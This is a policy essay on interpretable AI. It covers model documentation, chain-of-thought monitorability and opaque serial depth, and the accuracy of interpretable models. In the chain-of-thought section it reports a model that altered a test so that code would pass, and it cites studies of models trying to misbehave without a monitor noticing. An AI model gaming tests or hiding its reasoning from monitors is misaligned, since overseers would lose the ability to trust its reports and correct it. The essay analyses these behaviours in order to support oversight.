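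Selbst and Barocas present records as a necessary complement to an explanation of the model, and concede that some models will "both defy intuition and resist normative clarity" even with good documentation. They claim that people can use records to answer questions that they could not answer by inspecting the model.

The pneumonia project shows how this might work. A careful reader of a file on the neural networks could have noticed the mismatch between what they predicted and what the hospital needed to know, without understanding their weights. She could then have asked which patients had survived because of extra treatment. She wouldn't have learned from the file alone that asthma was the problem, which the readable model showed.

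Readable models need documentation too. The lender's scoring table fits on a page, but the page doesn't show that all 50,000 records concern people the lender had already approved. The table may work badly for the kinds of people the lender used to refuse. A regulator would learn from the file that the records left these people out, and would need to know that whether the lender used the table or the trees.

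A more troubling version of the objection is that the file may be unreliable, because the company writes it and can tidy up its reasons afterwards. Coglianese reports research, including studies of state pollution-prevention programmes and a food-safety rule for juice, showing that management-based rules have led firms in other fields to reduce risks. But he finds the long-term evidence less clear, and worries that impact assessments and audits may become "rote paperwork exercises over time".

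Outsiders can guard against this by testing the claims in the file. If the lender reports that a scoring table misclassified 9.0% of its test loans, an examiner with the same data can train their own table and see whether the lender made a serious attempt at one. The engineer in the imagined lawsuit could face similar questions about her comparison with and without social-media data. Such tests require skilled staff and access to the data, and Coglianese stresses that regulators must build the capacity to judge how well firms manage their models. Regulators also need some power to act when a claim fails the test, which the American agencies have largely given up for departures from SR 26-2 itself.

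Selbst and Barocas expect records to become more useful as they accumulate. Once regulators have seen many records with the same mistake, such as training only on approved borrowers, they can treat a failure to check for it as carelessness. A legislature could then hold developers liable for negligence, or protect those who made the standard checks.

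## The case for keeping advanced language models reasoning in readable text

Rudin's ban would not cover a chatbot, and the American guidance on bank models excludes generative AI. Nobody knows how to replace a large language model with a scoring table, but the most capable language models write out intermediate steps in readable text before answering a hard question. These steps are known as a chain of thought.

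Many safety researchers want developers to keep models reasoning in readable text, because newer designs could let a model do the same reasoning in numbers that nobody can follow. A law against those designs would be an unusual model-class restriction, because it would allow the computation behind each step to remain opaque but limit how much a model can work out between readable steps.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

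A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most large models are transformers, which pass numbers for each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can also use the numbers from earlier tokens. After the top layer, the model chooses the next token, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom layer.

Results can therefore move up the stack or forward to later tokens, but they can return from the top to the bottom only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that this limits how many calculations a transformer can do one after another, though it can do an enormous number side by side. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down a partial result and read it back. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone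 so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

Some problems seem to need long sequences of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions when chance affects the results. An ordinary program can solve such problems in a reasonable time, but if some widely believed conjectures are true, no short sequence of steps can solve them all, even with a great many processors working at once.

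The written steps help anyone overseeing the model. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that was supposed to make some code work but instead altered a test so that the existing code would pass. It had already written in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" the test. A regulator who looked only at results might have seen only that the code passed.

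Latent reasoning lets a model reason without writing text. In a 2024 design from Meta called Coconut, the model skips the token and feeds the numbers from its top layer back into the bottom one. Developers have a reason to want this, because a model's internal state can carry far more information than a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token carries about 17 bits of information. Its internal state at each layer has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each would carry 32,768 bits.

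Journalists and researchers often call the unreadable numbers "neuralese". The word also covers numbers that AI agents (programs that act on their own) pass to each other instead of text.

### Counting the steps between readable points

A rule that limits unwritten reasoning needs a way to measure it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than the number of layers, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others. They break a calculation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, then find the longest chain in which every operation has to wait for the one before it. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step.

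Their worked example is a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). All four units do this at once, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The layer adds 4.
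- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which adds 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening the layers raises it less than adding layers does. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps, while adding four takes two. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

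Opaque serial depth applies the same count to the stretches between points that people can read. For a readable point u, let f_u be the calculation that produces it from the readable points before it. Then

Depth(f_u) = min over circuits C that compute f_u of (the longest path through C)

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

The circuits must also be a reasonable size. Otherwise a giant table listing the right answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, although nobody could build it.

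Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one circuit that implements the model, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download, and treated every token as readable. In the formulas, T is the length of the text in tokens.

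| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the largest model.

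The researchers also published a program that computes a bound in a few seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high, but it needs only a model's design, so a developer can run it before training.

Depth grows very differently in other designs. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the model holds for each token, and K is the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column is my illustration, ignoring constant factors, for a model with 60 layers and a D of 8,192 whose text grows from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens.

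| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Effect of doubling the text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | About 3% deeper |
| Recurrent network, which carries unreadable numbers from token to token | (L + T) × log D | About twice as deep |
| Latent chain of thought | L × K × (log T + log D) | About twice as deep, if the latent steps double too |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one conversation to the next | No limit in these terms | Each conversation can add more |

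If Gemma 3 27B reasoned for 1,000 latent steps without writing a token, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

All these figures depend on the definition of "readable", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no clean one exists. They suggest checking whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about how the model reached its result, and considering what the developer trained the text to do. A model that first learned to imitate human writing probably uses words much as people do, but this becomes less certain as developers train it more heavily to get right answers.

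### Redwood Research's test for a readable step

The AI safety group Redwood Research tried to settle this question in November 2026 with *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). The paper keeps the basic measure but defines a readable step by tests that someone can apply without reading the model's output.

First, the developer must have trained the model to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images, and the step must have started as a sample from that imitation. Second, nearly every token the model can write must have got its meaning from that training. Coconut fails this test, and so does abstract chain of thought, a design in which the developer adds new tokens with no link to human language. Third, the developer must not change the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data. A design that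 averages several words into one input fails this test because the average isn't a word.

Training works backwards from a model's errors, adjusting each earlier calculation to make the later ones more accurate. If a developer runs this process back through the written steps, the steps can turn into a code suited to the later layers, so the paper doesn't count such steps as readable.

Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

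L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The 60-layer model above has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 on a text of 131,072 tokens. Among models with downloadable weights that reason in text, none exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly for years. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before writing each token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops. A latent chain of thought multiplies it by the number of latent steps, so 100 steps would take the 60-layer model to 516,000.

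Recurrence doesn't always make a model's depth large. Mamba, a recurrent design, passes unreadable numbers from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can do the same work in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. A statute that banned "recurrent" models would ban Mamba for little benefit.

Anyone who knows a model's design, training plan and intended use can calculate its NLS depth before training begins. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), does not change it. Knowing the depth in advance helps a rule-maker, because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to argue that the model is safe enough. The lender, by contrast, could measure its error rates only once it had a finished model to test.

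A drawback of NLS depth is that it misses much of what happens in training. It stays the same if a model's chain of thought becomes garbled, or if a developer trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. A shallow model that learns by copying a deep one might also pick up some of the deep model's dangerous abilities, and no one could tell from the shallow model's own depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to say when they train one model on another that has high depth.

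NLS depth also gives odd results for a few designs. Models that write by revising a whole passage at once can count as shallow, even though the researchers expect their reasoning to be harder to read than an ordinary chain of thought. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of long chains of very small calculations, which the researchers attribute to a flaw in the definition. Kimi K3 also has a high depth for its number of layers, but in its case the researchers consider the increase somewhat concerning. If models already reason at length in numbers, their NLS depth does not change when they switch from sending each other text to sending each other numbers.

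### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported on OpenAI's new model, Astra. According to Hashim's account, an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told the publication that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. The technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but it also lets the model do more computation before producing any text. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

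OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

The report and the reply can both be true. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so a looped transformer can easily stay within Pachocki's limit. If Astra does, it is capable of far less latent reasoning than Coconut makes possible and must still write down much of its work.

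However, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling of depth would equal years of growth among ordinary transformers. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If the previous model had 70% of GPT-4's depth, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be nearly three times as deep as the previous one. Outsiders can't calculate the actual depth from Pachocki's ratio, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

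OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, according to Sheffield and colleagues, who cite the system card (the safety document OpenAI published with the model). They say the cause is unclear and that greater depth is consistent with the public evidence. Changes in training could also explain the drop in monitorability. The drop therefore doesn't show that the anonymous source was right, and monitoring may not work even if Pachocki's statement about depth is true.

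Some critics object to even small steps in this direction. Hashim reports that they wanted a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, and saw Astra as "crossing the Rubicon". That norm would be clear, but it would need a definition of what counts as giving up monitorability. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer also increases its depth, and nobody objects to that.

### The monitorability tax

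Delaney and colleagues explain why developers might abandon readable reasoning even if most would like to keep it. Latent reasoning might perform similarly and run more cheaply. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but a company that did so alone could lose customers to one that didn't.

The monitorability tax is the overall cost to a developer of keeping a model monitorable, which has to be weighed against the benefit to society. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with readable reasoning costs $1.00 to complete a task. If a model with latent, unreadable reasoning could do the same work for 90 cents, the tax would be 10 cents. A company might pay that willingly, since its own engineers also need to find out why a model went wrong. If the latent model cost 25 cents, the tax would be 75 cents on every task, and few companies would keep paying it for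 long if their rivals did not.

The best policy depends on how much performance models lose by reasoning in readable text. Companies might agree among themselves to accept a small loss, but a large one would probably require a law, and a law in one country might push the work to another. Nobody has a reliable figure for the performance loss in leading models. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, cites an early indication from a July 2026 study of experimental agents that communicated without words. They finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens, and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

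If cost were proportional to time, the tax would be near the 75-cent end. But these agents were experimental, and they mostly saved time on communicating with each other. A single large model working through a proof might save much more or much less.

### Disclosure, promises, laws and treaties

The least intrusive option is to make companies disclose what they are building. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to report the depth of their most advanced general-purpose models and for outsiders to verify the figures, but sets no limit on depth. The reports would also cover unreleased prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. One reason to include prototypes is that a company can drop a design more easily while it is still a research project.

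The outside checkers could interview employees and would not need to see the design. Employees would also have a way to tell the checkers if the company's figures were wrong. Companies could state a model's depth as a multiple of a downloadable model's depth, with both calculated the same way. If OpenAI had followed this procedure, Pachocki's factor of two would have been relative to a model anyone could examine, and someone outside the company would have confirmed the figure.

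Redwood also wants companies to share evidence, perhaps every six months, about how well people can monitor their models, and to let independent experts see the full results and run their own tests. Each company would publish a policy saying which designs might reduce monitorability, what evidence would reassure it, and how it trades off monitorability against performance. These disclosures would reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies that. They would also give legislators the evidence about the monitorability tax that they would need before going further.

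Companies can also promise to avoid latent reasoning, and Microsoft has come closest to doing so. Scribner reports that its draft code of conduct forbids its own models to use neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as a 37-page draft meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Such a promise is easy to make before latent reasoning offers an advantage, and the company can rewrite the code when it does. OpenAI staff co-wrote a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and urged developers to study how to preserve it, but a year later their company was defending Astra.

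A domestic law could make Redwood's reports compulsory or set a maximum depth. A maximum would be easier to write than it sounds, at least for extreme cases. An arbitrary cap of 50,000, for example, would allow every downloadable text-reasoning model nearly three times its current depth, but would exclude the 60-layer model after ten latent steps. Rudin's rule depends on accuracy gaps of a few tenths of a percentage point, while the two groups here can differ in depth by a factor of hundreds. Looped transformers would blur this division because their depth can fall anywhere in between, and a developer could add one loop at a time until it reached the cap.

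A domestic law would not bind foreign developers, so if keeping reasoning readable put developers at a large disadvantage, governments would need an international agreement. They would then have to verify claims about secret designs in countries that may be military rivals. Interviews with employees might satisfy a domestic regulator but would be less convincing to a foreign government. Delaney and colleagues sketch ways to check compliance under company agreements, domestic law and treaties, and recommend that governments start building the capacity to do so before deciding on a rule. They also want developers to publish monitorability tests with each new model, and outside researchers to look for ways to control unreadable models in case efforts to prevent them fail.

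### What Microsoft asked lawmakers to do

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft published a report on AI safety, and its president, Brad Smith, warned about neuralese in a blog post. Smith said laboratories were developing models that increasingly reason internally, which makes their inferences "difficult to monitor". Scribner notes that Smith did not say which agents he believed were communicating this way or how common it was.

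Some coverage overstated the proposals. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) added that the company "Wants It Banned". The subheading made the narrower claim that Microsoft wanted lawmakers to restrict such reasoning and communication "without meaningful human oversight".

Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, lists five requests Microsoft made to Congress, none of which would ban a model design. Microsoft wants legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, safety regulation with government tests for the most advanced models, a duty on cloud companies to know who is using AI models through them, better preparation for accidents, and more international cooperation. But Smith named two uses that he thinks should be off limits to private companies. Constantin (2026),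 in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that these are AI built to break encryption and AI that keeps improving itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

The summary of Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is more tentative about prohibitions than Smith's post, and calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether some capabilities should be off limits. Its firmest demand is that governments test the most advanced models before release. It also proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI systems that do AI research on their own, with stricter safeguards as they become more capable and act more freely. Legislation would authorize officials in advance to demand more information or testing and, if necessary, to restrict a developer's access to computing power.

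*Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that developers should have to be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in research, and it treats readable reasoning as one of the conditions for that autonomy. It quotes Microsoft's draft code: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." Under Microsoft's approach, a company might build a latent-reasoning model and use it for limited tasks, but could not let it run a research programme unless people could still monitor it. This is narrower than a ban and puts the burden on the developer when the danger is greatest.

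Microsoft's proposal leaves room for dispute over what counts as being able to monitor an agent, which the depth measures could help settle. Its coverage is also incomplete. Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt downloadable models from government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. These models include Kimi K3, whose depth Redwood found somewhat concerning. Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. Faisal (2026) adds in *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* that Smith accepts that regulation could favour big companies like his own, but thinks they would find it harder to capture public law than self-regulation.

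### The case against limits

Limits on latent reasoning would make models slower and more expensive than they could be. The experimental agents saved tokens by not writing out reasoning that an overseer would have read, so a developer can't have the full saving and keep the full record. Faster, cheaper models would help people who have nothing to do with AI risk, such as patients waiting for a diagnosis. A cap would reduce performance in every use of a model, including those where nobody would ever look at the reasoning. Microsoft's condition on research autonomy is better in this respect because it applies only where monitoring matters most.

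International competition makes any efficiency lost by keeping reasoning in readable text harder to accept. If a country limited its own developers' use of latent reasoning, the most capable models might come from somewhere without such limits, and its government would have less influence over how they were built. Supporters of limits can answer that this is a reason to start with disclosure and negotiation while the size of the efficiency loss is still unknown. This answer is weaker if latent reasoning turns out to be several times more efficient.

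The most serious objection is that readable text may not reflect the reasoning that produced an answer. Hashim notes that chains of thought don't completely record what happens inside a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly note that a readable token, by their measure, captures part of the state of a calculation at one moment and need not explain the method. In the terms used for the lender's models, a language model with a chain of thought is still a black box. Like a post-hoc explanation, its text can leave things out, though the model does use the text to reach the answer.

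This objection is weaker for problems that require deep reasoning, because a model has less room to leave things out when it can't solve the problem without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that gave models tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. Researchers tried to get the models to misbehave without an automatic monitor noticing in the text, but the models struggled. Those models are old now, and more capable ones may be better at evading a monitor. The results also provide little evidence about easy tasks, where a model could settle on a bad action in a single pass. Readable text is therefore better protection against long, complicated plans than against simple misconduct.

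Even honest text can mislead a reader. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents had to agree on names for six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents used words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. A person reading their messages would recognise every word but misunderstand most of them. Because the agents communicated in ordinary text, a limit on depth would not have prevented this.

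Baronchelli proposes reading what agents write alongside what they do, and Microsoft's report also calls for independent evidence of agents' actions. Developers are working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. If these became reliable, the case for limiting latent reasoning would be weaker. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such tools will fully replace a chain of thought, and expect them to work less well as models grow. They recommend reporting depth with direct tests of monitorability, because a developer could meet any cap on depth with a model whose written reasoning had become useless.

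## Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

Rudin's proposed ban would sacrifice little accuracy if simple models usually predict as well as complex ones. If they rarely do, it would forbid very little, because it allows a black box wherever one is more accurate. Simple models often come close to the best complex ones on tables of facts about people, but not on photographs and text.

### Why a good simple model may exist

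In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman still believed that accuracy generally required complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect supports the opposite conclusion, because if many models are good, some are likely to be simple.

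Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest error. For a chosen margin θ,

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

If the best model misclassifies 8.6% of loans and θ is 0.5 percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 9.1% of them. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

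Suppose that F has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple, and that simple models are as likely as the others to be in the set. The chance that none of the 526 is in the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so there is almost certainly a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best. If only 0.1% of the models were in the set, the chance that at least one of the 526 was in it would drop to about 41%.

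Semenova and her co-authors admit that this set-up is artificial, because real simple models are not a random sample and may all miss the same pattern. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. A large enough Rashomon set must then contain a simple model. But a scoring table can't come close to a model whose predictions depend on particular combinations of four facts, so the first condition may fail where complexity is useful.

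Nobody can count the good models in a class as large as all neural networks, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several very different methods reach about the same error, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. Even then, the theory guarantees only a model within θ of the best, which might not meet Rudin's condition of equal accuracy.

### How chance in the outcome helps simple models

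*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the often large Rashomon sets for data about people to noise, meaning chance in the outcome itself. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day of his release.

Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model's error rate rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p), rises from 0.048 to 0.177. With 1,000 training cases, an analyst's estimate of the error rate will typically be off by 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.7.

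This makes it easier for a bad model to look good by luck, especially in a complex class, which contains more models that could do so. When the analyst tries the chosen model on fresh cases, it does worse than it did in training, so she switches to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class are good, so she may find one that is simpler still. The researchers proved that this share is larger for decision trees under certain conditions, and found the same pattern when they computed the share, called the Rashomon ratio, on 19 datasets.

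They also reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees tended to rise. They concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like these.

The argument weakens as the amount of data grows. With 100,000 cases, the typical measurement error in the example would be 0.13 points, and a complex model could pick up real patterns too faint to find in 1,000 cases. A national lender with millions of records therefore has less reason to simplify its model than a hospital with a few thousand.

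Rudin thinks the argument does not apply to problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, where complex networks dominate. On many noisy problems, she writes, these networks "haven't made a dent". She also counts more models as simple than Breiman does, including anything that fits on a sheet of paper, such as an optimised decision tree or an additive model, which is made of separate curves, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records.

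### The FICO challenge

The best-known test of these claims is FICO's 2018 lending contest. The company released data on 10,459 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and asked researchers to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), each record had 23 inputs, and applicants counted as failing to repay if they were ever more than 90 days overdue within two years.

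Rudin's team entered an additive model that combines ten smaller models, each covering related facts such as missed payments or the length of a credit history. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares it with other methods on data the team had first prepared by dividing each input into ranges. The last column shows the chance that the model ranks a person who failed to repay as riskier than one who repaid.

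| Model | Accuracy | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-part additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 0.771 |

The team tested each model on ten different tenths of the data, and accuracy varied by about two points from one tenth to another, which is more than the differences among the top four models. XGBoost's accuracy fell to 70.9% when it used the original inputs, so preparing the data mattered more than choosing between XGBoost and the additive model. IBM researchers did nearly as well with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports 72% accuracy for those rules, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

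The contest supports Rudin, but it was a favourable case. One of the 23 inputs was an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, so the contest's models could use an earlier model's prediction. The people who built the additive model also ran the comparison. And FICO's scoring rewarded clear explanations. Data scientists saw the explanations without the predictions and had to guess what the model had predicted. Correct guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%.

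FICO had seen similar results much earlier. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, a researcher there who replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

### Additive models against boosted trees and TabPFN

Simple models do less well in broader tests. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets chosen from 1,053 to represent real-world data. The main interpretable model tested on it is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model.

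The table gives results from *TabArena* (2025) after the testers had tuned each method and combined several versions of it. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. Improvability is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the listed method's, averaged across datasets.

| Method | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
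|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | Pretrained network | 1414 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |

On these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 76% of datasets. If the best method misclassified 8.6% of a lender's test loans, these averages would put CatBoost at about 9.3% and the EBM at about 10.0%. These figures are rough because the benchmark measures error differently for different tasks. The 51 datasets could also include a group of very noisy ones on which all the methods tie, which the average would not show. Still, the gap is bigger than one would expect from Rudin's account.

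Pretrained networks have since moved further ahead. TabPFN is a transformer trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives it the past loans and the new applicant together, and it makes a prediction without further training. It is opaque in an unusual way, because an auditor would have to study how the network uses all 50,000 past loans each time it scores an applicant.

By November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) had ranked 99 methods on the same 51 datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 won 92% of its pairwise comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives CatBoost's improvability as 16.1%, about twice the 2025 figure, presumably because the best competing methods had improved. If the EBM is still as far behind CatBoost as it was in 2025, the best methods now have roughly 22% less error than the EBM. Rudin's July 2025 remark that complex networks had not made a dent could still be true of the noisiest problems,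 but it is no longer true of tabular data in general.

Additive models do better on small datasets. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared methods on regression problems (predicting a number) with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 columns. They used TabPFN to find combinations of inputs that mattered, and added four of these to an EBM. The resulting model's average rank was 2.26, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. But the method is promising for regulators because it uses an opaque model to improve a readable one, then leaves the opaque model out of the decision.

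The choice among interpretable models often matters little for yes-or-no predictions, which include most decisions about loans and bail. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 79 such datasets and found that most of their scores overlapped, with the explainable boosting machine (EBM) slightly ahead. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the EBM and a method that searches for a short formula clearly led. The study also found that methods designed to produce very compact models take much longer to train.

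Two of the six datasets in Koike (2026), in *BAM*, show how much the answer can vary. The bicycle-rental dataset is scored by error, so lower is better, and the diabetes dataset is again scored by the chance of a correct ranking.

| Model | Bicycle rentals: error | Diabetes: correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM with one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Koike's model, with 15 simple terms for pairs of inputs | 66.0 | 0.824 |
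| EBM with unrestricted terms for pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

For diabetes, a linear model does nearly as well as any other model in the table. For bicycles, allowing pairs of inputs to interact halves the EBM's error, perhaps because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends.

But Koike argues that the EBM's terms for pairs of variables are so jagged that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. His own model restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley, and loses some accuracy as a result. Another problem, raised by John (2025) in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, is that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. If income and age rise together, part of the effect of one can move to the other's curve without changing any prediction. So whether interpretable models lose accuracy depends partly on how strictly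 one defines "interpretable".

### Prototype networks for images

A scoring table for photographs would have to give points to individual pixels, which mean nothing on their own. Researchers have instead tried to make part of a neural network readable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet, which classifies images by comparing parts of them with parts of training images.

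*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how ProtoPNet classifies a photograph. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each patch. ProtoPNet also stores prototypes, each corresponding to a patch from a real training image. For each prototype, it measures the distance to every patch of the new photograph and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score. It then multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class.

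If a bird's head scores 3 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and its throat scores 2, then with weights of 1.2 and 1.0 the two scores add 3 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.6 to the total for that species. A person can look at the matching patches and see whether they are alike.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is "comparable" to that of the same network without prototypes. To match some of the best deep models, they had to combine several ProtoPNets, so a person has several times as many comparisons to check. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) found no loss for an earlier design on handwritten digits, where it reached 99.22% accuracy against about 99.2% for an ordinary network. Digits are an easy test, however. Rudin adds that prototype networks are harder to train.

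Only the last stage of ProtoPNet is readable. An opaque network still produces the numbers that determine whether two image patches are alike, and a person can't see whether it matched them by colour, shape or something else. ProtoPNet keeps most of its accuracy partly because most of the model is still opaque, so it isn't strong evidence that a fully interpretable image model would be as accurate.

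### Weight-sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make language models easier to understand by training transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, which removes most of the connections. They looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can do a particular task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar error at predicting text. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse at the task, which shows that it relied on the circuit.

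*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could also explain a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

These models are very small by current standards. The 2026 study tested one sparse model that writes code and another trained on simple stories. The ordinary model it used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million parameters, while the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion, nearly 400 times as many. The study describes sparse transformers as having only "some language modeling capability".

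Sparse networks are also likely to be expensive. They have fewer non-zero weights than ordinary networks of the same size, so they have to be much larger to perform as well. If one weight in 100 were non-zero, a network with 70 million non-zero weights would need space for 7 billion weights in total.

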